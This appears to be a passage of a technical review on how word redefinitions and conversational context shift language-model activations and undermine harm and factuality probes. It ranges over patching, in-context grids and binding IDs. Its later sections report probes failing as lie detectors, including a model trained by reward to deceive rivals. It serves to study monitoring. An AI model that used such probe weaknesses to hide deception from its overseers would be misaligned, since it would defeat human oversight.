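### The old meaning competes with the right answer

A model can give the right answer while the old meaning still pulls against it. Wang measured that pull with a test modelled on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. With "doctor" defined as "forest", the prompt asks for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", and the familiar rival is "hospital". For a prompt x, the model's preference for the right answer is

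S(x) = log P(forest | x) − log P(hospital | x)

The neutral prompts use a word such as "class" in place of "doctor". Interference is the amount of preference lost when the redefined word is "doctor":

Δ = average S(neutral prompts) − S(doctor prompt)

Both kinds of prompt contain "forest", so any advantage it gains simply from having appeared in the text should largely cancel out.

For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, S was 8.03 with "doctor" and 16.78 with "class". These are natural logarithms, so "forest" was about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital" with "doctor" and about 19 million times as probable with "class". The right answer was more probable both times, so a test of accuracy would have found no difference. The interference averaged 8.61 over six neutral words.

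Wang tested 176 redefinitions, each in four kinds of prompt, on 11 model settings with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference was positive in every setting, from 1.31 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 2.71 for Qwen2.5-7B. The old association therefore typically reduced the odds favoring the right answer by a factor of about 4 to 15. But Gemma-2-9B-Instruct showed positive interference in only 61% of its cases, so the average does not reliably predict the result for any one redefinition.

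The redefinitions fell into four families. The last column shows how much interference increases with each one-unit increase in the model's usual preference for the familiar rival.

| Family | Example | Average interference | Effect of a stronger old association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | small means big | 1.16 | 0.026, not distinguishable from zero |
| Arbitrary | doctor means forest | 3.97 | 0.202 |
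| Several existing senses | jaguar means car | 2.66 | 0.150 |
| Technical definition | thread means process | 2.54 | 0.185 |

Interference was greatest for arbitrary definitions, the family that best matches in-context rebinding. For "jaguar" and "thread", the supposedly new sense probably appeared in the model's training data. Antonyms are harder to compare with the other families because their prompts used the phrase "a synonym of", while the others used "a word related to".

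Wang measured the strength of the old association by asking for a word related to "doctor" without any glossary and subtracting the log probability of "forest" from that of "hospital". In a regression on 7,744 cases, each extra unit of this difference was associated with 0.114 more units of interference, after controlling for word frequency, the kind of prompt, the model's size and family, and several other factors.

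The effect per unit is modest, but it matters for a harm probe. Words that strongly suggest danger are the most likely to trigger a probe that tracks words, and their old meanings may also be the hardest to override in a model. This remains a prediction, because Wang's items weren't chosen to test alarming words. We also can't tell from the output whether interference comes from partial uptake or from a trace of the old word that survives full uptake. The toy model treats these as separate terms.

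### Patching the definition

Activation patching can test whether a particular activation affects a model's output. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves an activation, then runs it on a second prompt and replaces the activation at the matching token and layer with the saved one. If the output moves towards the first prompt's output, the activation has a causal effect.

Wang copied activations from neutral prompts into prompts with a redefined word, using five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. In one such prompt, "small" means "big", the right synonym for "small" is "big", and the familiar rival is "tiny". The margin M is the model's raw score for "big" minus its raw score for "tiny", before it converts scores into probabilities. Recovery is the share of the lost margin that patching restores:

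R = (M after patching − M redefined) / (M neutral − M redefined)

If the margin is 6 in the neutral prompt, 2 in the redefined one and 5 after patching, then R is 0.75. A value of 1 means full recovery, and a negative value means patching made the margin worse.

Wang patched three positions: the word being redefined, the word that supplies its new meaning, and the later mention of the redefined word. Patching all three at the best layer gave an average recovery of 0.92 to 1.06, depending on the model. At the same layer, the best pair, which was always the redefined word and its later mention, gave 0.59 to 0.89.

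Recovery from that pair isn't very informative in the early layers. The two prompts contain different words at those positions, so copying their activations near the input is almost the same as replacing the words. The activation at "big" is more informative because the token is the same in both prompts, and its activation differs only because the tokens before it differ. Adding it to the pair raised recovery by 0.11 to 0.36, which suggests that a definition's effect on the answer depends on the word that supplies the meaning as well as the word it redefines.

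Wang then kept the first and last patches but took the middle activation from a different item, such as one where the new meaning was "sad". Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and average recovery was below zero in every model. Taking all three activations from a different item also failed.

The separate scores for the right answer and its rival help explain why. The successful patch lowered the rival's score by 3.1 to 11.1 units, and the failed patches lowered it by 5.3 to 13.7, so the failed patches suppressed the old association at least as much. But they also lowered the right answer's score by 7.6 to 16.9 units. The successful patch left that score within 2 units of its starting point in four of the five models and lowered it by about 7 in the fifth.

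The old meaning can therefore weaken without the model adopting the new one. If a medical probe's score falls after a glossary redefines "doctor", the model may have adopted the new meaning, or it may no longer represent either one clearly. A tester would need to check for the new meaning directly, for example with a second probe for woodland.

Wang acknowledges a weakness in the donor experiment. An activation from an item about "sad" differs from one about "big" both in the word itself and in its connection to the redefined word, and either difference could have caused the failure. Separating them would require a donor from another definition with the same new meaning.

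The patching also covers only antonyms, the largest family in the test set and the closest to the original Stroop task. Wang limited it to items where the relevant words were single tokens, the two prompts had equal length and interference was positive, since R is useful only when there is lost margin to restore. This left 32 items for four models and 14 for the fifth. Antonyms were the only family in which a stronger old association didn't predict more interference, so the patching can't explain why it did in the other families. Wang also didn't patch arbitrary redefinitions such as "doctor" for "forest".

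### Comparing the output with the activations

The experiments by Goworek and Dubossarsky and by Wang measure outputs, and the patching also measures what causes them. Neither study runs a harm probe. A probe reads activations, which can contain information that the output doesn't reveal.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found a clear gap between what models represent and what they can use. It used the method from *ICLR*, in which familiar words follow one another according to an arbitrary map. In four open models, the activations came to match the map about equally well whether the sequence appeared in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. But the models reliably continued the sequence only when it was in their own reply, and often failed to name a valid next word when it was in the user's message.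 A test of the output would therefore have found that the models learned the map poorly, even though the new structure was present in their activations.

In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) found the opposite gap, where the output follows the prompt but the model still represents the ordinary meaning internally. Liu gave models eight examples that were all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Six models chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time. Decoding the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B directly into words gave "dog" almost every time, but by layer 14 of 16 it never did. In another model, Pythia-1B, replacing attention activations at three layers with those from correctly labeled prompts recovered 98.4% of the lost probability of "dog". A probe on the middle layers could therefore have detected the dog correctly even when the model answered "cat".

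For each redefined text, a test of a harm probe therefore needs both the probe's score at its usual token and the model's preference between completions that fit the old and new meanings. If the two disagree, the probe isn't necessarily wrong, but someone should check other layers and tokens for that text.

This comparison has to be made text by text, because the averages can match even when the probe and the model often disagree. Suppose a model adopts the new meaning in 75 of 100 texts, and a probe's score also fits the new meaning in 75. If these are the same 75 texts, the probe always agrees with the model. But the probe's score could instead fit the new meaning in only 50 of the texts where the model adopted it, and in all 25 where the model didn't. The probe would then disagree with the model on half the texts.

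## How a word's representation changes with layer and context

Measurements of real models show that some information about which word was used remains at every layer, and that the layers where the word is hardest to detect are not the ones where its meaning is clearest. A developer therefore can't rely on reading a late layer to stop a probe from tracking words instead of meanings.

### The word fades in the middle layers, and so does the meaning

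In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a separate linear probe at each layer to identify the exact token from its activation. They used Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and two models trained to judge whether texts have similar meanings. The probes did very well in the early layers and worst around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before declining again near the end.

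Rizwan and colleagues also tested how well each layer's activations supported tasks that depend on meaning, such as classifying and retrieving texts. On most kinds of task, performance dipped or stalled about 40% to 60% of the way through the model. It usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. The middle layers had lost some information about the word without representing meaning more clearly, so they may not be a good place for a harm probe.

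Another of their tests compares three sentences, such as "The doctor followed the nurse", "The nurse walked ahead of the doctor" and "The nurse followed the doctor". The second means much the same as the first, while the third reuses the first sentence's words but reverses its meaning. A layer passes if the activations for the first two sentences are closer to each other than either is to the third. Failures were most common at roughly the depth where the exact token was hardest to identify. They became rarer in later layers but did not disappear. Even the two models trained on similarity did poorly when only an attribute or a relation had changed.

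Shared words cause the most trouble in the layers where words are hardest to decode. A likely explanation is that the two tests need very different amounts of information about a word. The token probe has to pick one token out of a vocabulary of more than 100,000, whereas a faint trace of the shared words may be enough to make two sentences look alike. A faint trace may also be enough for a medical probe, which only has to distinguish words like "doctor" from words like "forest". The token probes were also linear, and the middle layers may hold the word in a form that they miss.

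### How much is word and how much is sense

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared how a word and its sense affect activations, using a design much like the four-cell test. They took 407 words with at least two distinct senses, such as "bank" (a riverbank or a savings bank), and compared activations for four kinds of pair: the same word in the same sense, the same word in different senses, two synonyms, and two unrelated words. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word in different senses produced more similar activations, on average, than two synonyms did.

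They summarise the comparison as a ratio:

R = (same word, different sense − synonyms) / (same word, same sense − unrelated words)

Each term is an average similarity. R is positive when the word contributes more than the meaning, and it reaches 1 when only the word contributes. From the first layer to the last, R fell from 0.74 to 0.29 in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and from 0.91 to 0.29 in Pythia-12B. The decline wasn't always steady. In LLaMA-2-13B, R was down to 0.26 by layer 10, rose to 0.48 at layer 20 and ended at 0.26, so moving a probe from layer 10 to layer 20 could have made it respond more to the word and less to the meaning.

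In the toy model, R equals (a² − b²)/(a² + b²), which is also the ratio of the score for "doctor" meaning a woodland to the score for an ordinary "doctor". Roughly, then, an R of 0.74 would mean that the redefined word keeps 74% of its medical score, and an R of 0.29 would mean that it keeps 29%. Both scores would still be on the medical side of zero.

A real probe could do better or worse than this. Ait Hou and Hwa compared whole sets of activations inside the multilayer perceptrons, whereas a probe usually reads one direction in the residual stream, where meaning might be stronger. Synonyms also rarely mean exactly the same thing, which makes the word look more important than it is. But the models had learned both senses of "bank" in training, and a sense that exists only in a glossary would probably affect the activations less.

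Ait Hou and Hwa then tried to isolate the effect of the word from that of its meaning. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activation of its synonyms from the average activation of the word. Synonyms have roughly the same meaning, so the difference should mostly reflect the word. They found the main directions along which the 62 differences varied, which they call the lexical identity subspace, and removed them from the activations. Removing 20 directions, less than 1% of the total, lowered R from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B. Removing 50 made R negative, so meaning then had a stronger effect than the word.

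Ait Hou and Hwa report that the removal made different senses of a word more similar and synonyms less similar. Those changes would have widened the gap between the two similarities, but the gap closed. The reported amounts are consistent with the gap closing if both signs are reversed. Synonyms would then have become more similar, as one would expect after removing the word.

A developer could try removing such directions before training a harm probe. This might not help with redefinitions, because the experiment used established senses. It could also discard useful information if some of the "word" directions carry meaning too.

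A word's sense can be easy to decode from a model's activations even where they encode the word itself more strongly. Ait Hou and Hwa trained classifiers to identify the intended sense of 20 ambiguous words. Classifiers using only the quarter of neurons that best distinguished the senses were right 89.8% of the time in GPT-2 and 89.3% in Pythia-1B. Those using neurons that responded similarly to both senses were right 83.6% and 84.6% of the time, respectively. These tests selected neurons and did not remove the 20 or 50 directions.

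Each of these classifiers handled only one word, so it couldn't rely on the word itself and had to use the sense. An ordinary harm dataset doesn't force a probe to use the sense, even if the sense is just as readable.

Sparse autoencoders don't always separate a word's senses either. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses an activation as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18% to 36% of the features that were active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both of its senses, and quadrupling the number of features made almost no difference. One GPT-2 feature responded this way to 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance".

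### Why ordinary accuracy can select the wrong layer

Developers often choose the layer where a probe does best on ordinary held-out examples. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) compared layers this way on social media posts about self-harm, using four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best layer was always the last or second to last, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82 on one collection of posts and 0.92 to 0.97 on another.

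Many of the errors at the best layers seem to come from tracking words rather than meaning. On the harder collection, most false alarms were advocacy posts, posts that opened with a content warning, or descriptions of someone else's crisis. These posts use alarming vocabulary but don't express the writer's own distress. The misses were mostly posts with figurative language or references to news, law or popular culture. The data may have encouraged such errors. The harmless posts in this collection belonged to none of six sensitive categories, which also included profanity and drugs, so a probe could score fairly well by detecting any sensitive vocabulary.

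The best layer also depends on the measure. For Llama-3.2-3B on the easier collection, the gap between the two classes' average scores was widest at layer 14 relative to the spread within each class, but the AUROC kept rising until layer 27.

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also fitted a mean-difference direction at every layer. Directions from neighbouring layers were similar, but those from the first and last thirds of a network were about 68° to 82° apart on average. They conclude from these angles that an early direction does not transfer to late layers, but they did not test one on late activations. Llorente-Saguer's two harm directions were similarly far apart and still worked in each other's place, so a wide angle doesn't prove that a direction will fail. It is still a good reason to refit a probe after moving it to another layer.

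The toy model shows how selection by ordinary accuracy can go wrong. Suppose one layer has a = 3 and b = 1, another has a = 1 and b = 2.5, and both have random normal noise with a standard deviation of 3 in every direction. A mean-difference probe trained on ordinary texts then has these AUROCs:

| Layer | Ordinary texts | Redefined texts |
|---|---|---|
| a = 3, b = 1 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| a = 1, b = 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

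A developer who had only ordinary texts would choose the first layer for the probe. The word is represented so strongly there that ordinary texts are easier to separate, but this also makes the probe rank most redefined texts in the wrong order. The early-layer truth probes of Poulis and colleagues failed on negated statements in the same way.

The developer therefore needs redefined texts both for choosing the layer and for testing the finished probe. The two sets should be separate because, with 32 layers to choose from, one layer may do well on a small set by luck.

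### Familiar words on an arbitrary grid

The senses of "bank" come from training. To find out how far context alone can rearrange a model's activations, Park and colleagues, in *ICLR*, gave familiar words new relations to one another without stating any definitions. Their main experiment works as follows:

1. Take 16 common, unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "car" and "milk", and put them in random places on a 4×4 grid.
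2. Start at one word and keep moving to a random neighbour above, below, left or right, writing down each word on the way. This gives a sequence such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera".
3. Give the model only the sequence, without the grid or an explanation. At each step, add up the probability it assigns to words that are next to the current one on the grid.
4. Average each word's activations over its recent appearances. Plot the 16 averages using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which they differ most.

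After a short sequence, the plot for Llama-3.1-8B shows no grid. After a long one, words that neighbour each other on the grid lie close together and the grid is visible, although the model has seen only a list of words. In a version with the words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" are close together at layer 6, as might be expected of two fruits. By layer 26 they are on nearly opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring.

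Park and colleagues measured the fit between the activations and the grid with a quantity called Dirichlet energy. In simplified form, it is

E = sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all neighbouring pairs i, j

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i. Two neighbours at a distance of 4 add 16 to the sum, and at a distance of 2 they add only 4, so the energy falls as neighbours move together. It would also fall to zero if every word had the same activation, but the plots show that this didn't happen. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the model first reorganises its activations and then uses the new arrangement to make predictions.

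The days of the week are a harder case because they already have an order, which models represent as a circle. Park and colleagues put the seven days on a ring in a scrambled order and again gave the model long sequences of neighbours. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the third and fourth showed the scrambled ring. PCA ranks components by how much variation they explain, so the old order still accounted for more of it than the new one. In the toy model, this would be a large a and a smaller b. Even so, with enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order.

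However, a word's position on a grid is a limited kind of meaning. An apple next to a car is still an apple, so a fruit probe should still give it a high score. The experiment shows that context can rearrange the activations of familiar words and that an old arrangement can remain alongside a new one, but it doesn't test what happens when a text states that an apple is a car.

### Copying neighbours or learning the structure

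*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for the grid. It involves two kinds of attention head that work together, as described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). Previous-token heads add information about the preceding token to the current one. Induction heads attend to whatever followed earlier appearances of the current word. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit makes "bird" more likely after the next "apple". Consecutive words in the sequence are always neighbours on the grid, so a model that copies earlier pairs will always give a valid answer, even without a map of the grid.

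To test this, Arditi switched off selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 of them. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 40% without the 32 strongest induction heads, and to about 30% without the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random left it at about 85%. The grid in the plots remained without the induction heads but broke up without the previous-token heads.

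That last result suggests where the grid comes from. A previous-token head mixes each word's activation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, the activation for "apple" becomes "apple" plus a little of everything next to it. Arditi imitated this by giving each of the 16 words a random vector and then adding the average of its neighbours' vectors:

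new eᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i

PCA revealed the grid after just one step of this kind. Arditi acknowledges that the imitation is incomplete. Real heads transform what they copy instead of simply adding it, and they are active from the start of the sequence, whereas the grid becomes clear only after many tokens.

This mixing could mislead someone testing a probe. If the activation at "doctor" contains some of the preceding word, a medical probe may score "the mossy doctor" lower than "the tired doctor" even when "doctor" means the same thing in both. A drop in the score after a redefinition is therefore informative only if the words just before "doctor" are the same in every condition.

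Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, deleted the three directions that held most of the grid, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Deleting three random directions had no effect, so the model seems to make some use of the grid. Switching off 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and deleting the grid directions as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance.

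Ransome also compared the directions across different sequences. The grid appeared along nearly the same directions when the same words kept the same places, but the directions were barely related when those words moved to new places. This could be a serious problem for a probe, because its direction is fixed. If definitions behave similarly, each new glossary could put its meanings along different directions, and a probe trained on some glossaries might fail on others. A tester can check for this by holding out whole glossaries, not just sentences.

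Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-27B sequences of words generated by walks on a hidden grid. Each of the grid's 16 places had four related words, and every visit produced one of them at random. The researchers left out certain pairs of words whose places were neighbours. After a long sequence, the model still favoured the correct neighbours on these unseen transitions, though less strongly than on ones it had seen. A circuit that only copies earlier pairs exactly couldn't do this, but one that matches similar words might, because the four words at each place had related meanings.

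As the context grew, the path from one token's activation to the next also became straighter in the middle layers, including on the unseen transitions. When the prompt instead consisted of example questions and answers, the path became straighter over the fixed formatting between question and answer, but it showed no consistent change over the answers, even when the model got them right. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models learn from context in more than one way. A glossary followed by a question looks more like a question-and-answer prompt than a long walk, so it may not reshape activations as a long walk does.

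### A causal test

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, May 2026) used activation patching to test whether the learned structure affects predictions. They made 200 pairs of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, each with a walk on a grid and a walk on a ring that ended at the same word. They copied the last token's activation from one prompt into the other and measured how far the prediction moved towards the first prompt's structure. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch, the effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

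The result at layer 30 is the least informative because the model has only 32 layers. By then the last token's activation is close to a finished prediction, so copying it largely copies the answer. The effect at layer 16 is better evidence about an intermediate representation, although that representation could still consist of neighbours the model had copied from earlier in the text.

To separate structure from copying, Kowalyshyn and colleagues looked at neighbours whose link to the final word had never appeared in the prompt that received the patch. From layer 26, the patch favoured these neighbours too. But the links could have appeared in the prompt that supplied the activation, so the patch may have carried over pairs that the model had seen there.

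They also took the average difference between grid and ring activations and added it to new ring prompts. At the greatest strength they tried, this moved predictions 45% of the way towards the grid. Random directions of the same length moved them by about 2%, and directions computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. A single direction can therefore carry some information about which structure applies, but far less than the full activation.

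A further experiment mixed the two kinds of walk in equal parts, using the same 16 words for both. The plots showed the grid and the ring in separate, perpendicular sets of directions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying alone would have blended them. One of their measurements fits less well, because the normalised Dirichlet energy should have fallen as the ring took shape but rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828. They conclude that the model uses both copying and a representation of the structure. Ransome's result supports this too, since removing the grid directions reduced the model's accuracy but left most of it intact.

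### A structure the model can barely use

Predicting the next word is an easy test because the model only has to continue a pattern. In a February 2026 study, Lepori and colleagues found that models often failed to continue a walk from the user's message. They also set a harder task, in which the model saw a long walk, then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid, and had to apply the rule to another word. On the 4×4 grid, the open models scored only about 40%. Some of them exceeded 75% when the prompt included each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues describe the representations that models learn from the walk as "largely inert".

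They also tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, reasoning models from 2025, which could apply some rules to words arranged in a line but did very poorly on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates. Newer models may be better at inferring the grid, but the improvement from giving the coordinates suggests that a glossary is easier to use than a pattern spread over a thousand words.

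In the open models, the activations for words in the rule examples also reflected the grid less faithfully than the activations for the same words during the walk. The activations for a redefined word could likewise reflect its new meaning less faithfully when the word returns in a user's question after a long passage that established that meaning. Testing a probe only within that passage might then overestimate how well it follows the new meaning in the question, where it has to work for monitoring.

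Some evidence suggests that context has a stronger effect. Wang cites a report by Yona and colleagues (2025) that repeated substitution can shift the meaning decoded from a word in later layers.

### A definition may link two words without changing either

In the explanations so far, a model can use a new meaning only after it appears in the redefined word's own activation. Alternatively, the model could mark "doctor" and "forest" as belonging together and look up "forest" only when it needs it. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) reports a mechanism of this kind for facts about people.

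One of their texts states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, a model has to connect him with Thailand and not with France. Feng and Steinhardt propose that it adds a matching tag, which they call a binding ID, to the activations of each pair:

activation at "Bob" = f(Bob) + tag for pair 2

activation at "Thailand" = g(Thailand) + matching tag for pair 2

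When a question mentions Bob, the model finds the country with the same tag as Bob. The tag depends on which pair Bob belongs to, not on what the pair contains, so Bob's activation doesn't need to include anything about Thailand.

They tested this in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries, leaving everything else unchanged. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Swapping the tags on the people had almost the same effect. Swapping both restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Using random vectors in place of the tags changed almost nothing.

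The model also kept the pairs together when Feng and Steinhardt changed the positions of the activations, which suggests that it matches tags rather than relying on the words' positions in the text. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) locates much of the relevant information in a small set of directions that encode order, such as whether a person came first or second in the text.

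If a model handled the definition of "doctor" as "forest" in this way, a probe with weights w and offset b would give the later "doctor" a score of

w·f(doctor) + w·(tag) + b

This sum does not depend on "forest". A glossary that defined "doctor" as "river" in the same position would produce the same tag and the same score. Even if the model answered every question about the redefined word correctly, a medical probe reading "doctor" could not detect the new meaning. Retraining the probe on all four cells wouldn't solve the problem, because the information would be at the definition and at whichever later token retrieved it.

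This would explain why David and Fomin found the ordinary week at the day's token and the scrambled week by the end of the sentence. It also fits Wang's patching experiments, in which both the redefined word and the word that supplied its new meaning mattered. But neither result shows that models use tags for definitions. Feng and Steinhardt studied names and attributes, and in one question-answering task they found a different mechanism that links the two items directly.

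A simple experiment could distinguish the possibilities by keeping the sentence about the doctor fixed, varying only the word that the glossary assigns to "doctor", and training a probe to identify that word from the activation at the later "doctor". If the probe fails there on held-out glossaries but succeeds a few tokens later, the model is looking the meaning up, and a harm probe would need to read those later tokens to track the meaning.

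## Probes whose readings reverse during a conversation

A text can change which claims a model treats as true without changing what any word means. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes for factuality on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and tracked their scores through whole conversations. On questions about the topic of the conversation, the probes ended up scoring false answers above true ones. None of the conversations redefined a word, so the result is only indirect evidence about redefinition, but it shows that a fixed probe's ranking of true and false answers can reverse within a single text.

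### Scoring both answers to a question

The experiment used two kinds of yes/no question. Generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, have answers that no conversation should change. Topic questions relate to the subject of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). A language model drafted the questions and wrote a second version of each with the opposite answer, and the researchers filtered the results by hand. "Yes" was the correct answer to half the questions.

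The researchers gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. They fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to separate right answers from wrong ones. As in the four-cell test, each answer word appears both as a right answer and as a wrong one, so a probe that only recognised "Yes" would rank the answers correctly for just half of the questions.

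Lampinen and colleagues summarise the probe's performance as a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the false answer. Suppose the factual answer scores 2.5 and the false answer −1.5 on one question, and they score 0.5 and 1.5 on another. The questions contribute 4 and −1, so the margin is 3. A negative margin means false answers score higher overall, but the margin can be positive even if the probe scores the false answer higher on some questions.

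Like AUROC, the margin doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. In one of the conversations, all the answers did drift somewhat towards the non-factual side.

### Opposite day

The first test used a short scripted exchange. The user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model agrees by saying that it is *not* opposite day. Two example questions with false answers follow, including one that says the Earth is larger than the Sun. The researchers then tested the probe on science questions it hadn't seen in training.

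Without the exchange, the probe separated true and false answers cleanly. The announcement alone substantially reduced the gap between their scores, and after the examples the false answers scored higher than the true ones. A probe for ethics, trained on questions about right and wrong conduct, reversed in the same way.

This may be because the training questions came without a conversation. In that setting, the factual answer is also the one a helpful assistant should give, so a probe can fit the labels by detecting either property. On opposite day, the assistant should give the false answer instead. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the factuality probe on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day versions of the generic questions, much as a developer might train a medical probe on both ordinary and redefined texts. They used the retrained probe for their main tests on longer conversations.

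### The retrained probe still reverses

One of those conversations was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras, the energy centres of some Indian religious traditions, and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers replayed each one as if Gemma had produced the model's side, and tested the probe at successive points.

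In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for topic questions became negative. Probes can lose accuracy on long inputs, but length alone can't explain this result, because the generic questions followed the same long text. The stable margin for generic questions is slightly less impressive than it looks, since the researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled generic questions in these conversations.

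Using a different layer wouldn't have prevented the reversal. The probe's readings on the topic questions were already reversed at the first layers where it could reliably recognise factual answers, and they stayed reversed in later layers. Lampinen and colleagues place those first layers about a third of the way up the network, but in their layer-by-layer plots they are layers 24 to 26, closer to 40% of the way up the 62-layer model.

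The researchers saw a similar reversal when they had Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation, changing the user's messages only where those replies required it. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The probe's scores swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

Explicit fiction changed the scores far less than the conversations did. The scores barely moved after Gemma appeared to write a story about a civilisation inside the Sun. They moved more after a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name.

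The researchers also extended the chakras conversation with a final exchange in which the user asks the model to review its answers and the scripted reply criticises them. The margin for the chakras questions then recovered substantially but remained below zero.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker version of the effect, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. The smallest model may be worse at using a long conversation, so its steadier readings don't necessarily make it easier to monitor. Qwen3 14B, from a different developer, reproduced the opposite-day reversals for factuality and ethics, with more noise. It answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation, so the researchers couldn't use it for the longer tests. The evidence from longer conversations therefore comes from one model family and a few scripts.

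Training without labels didn't help either. Contrast-Consistent Search looks for a direction that gives consistent scores to the "yes" and "no" versions of each question, without using labels for which is true. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that got at least 90% of held-out generic questions right. After the conversations, these probes were often at or below chance on topic questions, and often below chance on generic questions too, which the supervised probe still classified well.

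### Changed answers and changed readings

The probe scores both "Yes" and "No" regardless of which the model would choose, so its margin doesn't show how the model would answer. The researchers measured the model's answers separately. The table compares the model's accuracy with how the retrained probe ranked true and false answers.

| Questions | Context | Model's accuracy | Probe's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
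| General facts | none | 99.0% | correct |
| General facts | opposite day | 11.8% | correct |
| General facts | either long conversation | 95.0% | correct |
| Consciousness | none | 86.4% | correct |
| Consciousness | consciousness conversation | 36.4% | reversed |
| Chakras | none | 77.8% | correct |
| Chakras | chakras conversation | 0% | reversed |

The chakras conversation is the worst case for using the probe as a lie detector. The model answered every chakras question wrongly, and the probe tended to rate those wrong answers as the factual ones. On opposite day the model also gave mostly false answers, but the retrained probe still ranked true answers higher, as it was trained to do.

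A probe's reading can also deteriorate while the model's answers stay good, so a developer who checks only the answers can miss it. After the exchange in which the model criticises itself, the margin on generic questions fell, although the model still got 94.8% of them right.

The consciousness result is harder to interpret. The percentages are consistent with a set of 22 questions, of which the model would have answered 8 correctly after the conversation. Someone guessing would get 8 or fewer right about one time in seven, so the model's answers may have become almost random while the probe's ranking reversed. People also disagree about the correct answers to some of these questions, which is one reason the researchers included the more clear-cut chakras conversation.

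Accuracy also fell on generic questions about the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. It dropped from 90.0% to 63.3% after the conversation in which the model calls itself a god.

### Did the probe ever measure truth?

A probe's readings can reverse while the model still represents the truth, if the probe was measuring something else from the start. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and instructs it to report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The required answer is therefore always the same as the true bit with an ally and always the opposite with a rival.

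A probe trained only on ally cases can't distinguish the two. Its AUROCs on rival cases, scored once against the truth and once against the required answer, must add up to exactly 1:

AUROC for truth + AUROC for required answer = 1

In a Gemma-2-9B model that Jayabahu trained by reward to play the game, the probe's AUROC was 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both ally and rival cases recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

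That second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a leftover copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu also tested bits that the model had to infer by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of case could also recover the inferred bits in later layers, but none of the models in that version deceived rivals reliably.

Other studies have the same ambiguity. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% under a truthful instruction to 10% under the deceptive one. Linear probes could still predict the instructed answer. But under the deceptive instruction that answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that detects the truth can predict the answer just as well if its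 sign is reversed.

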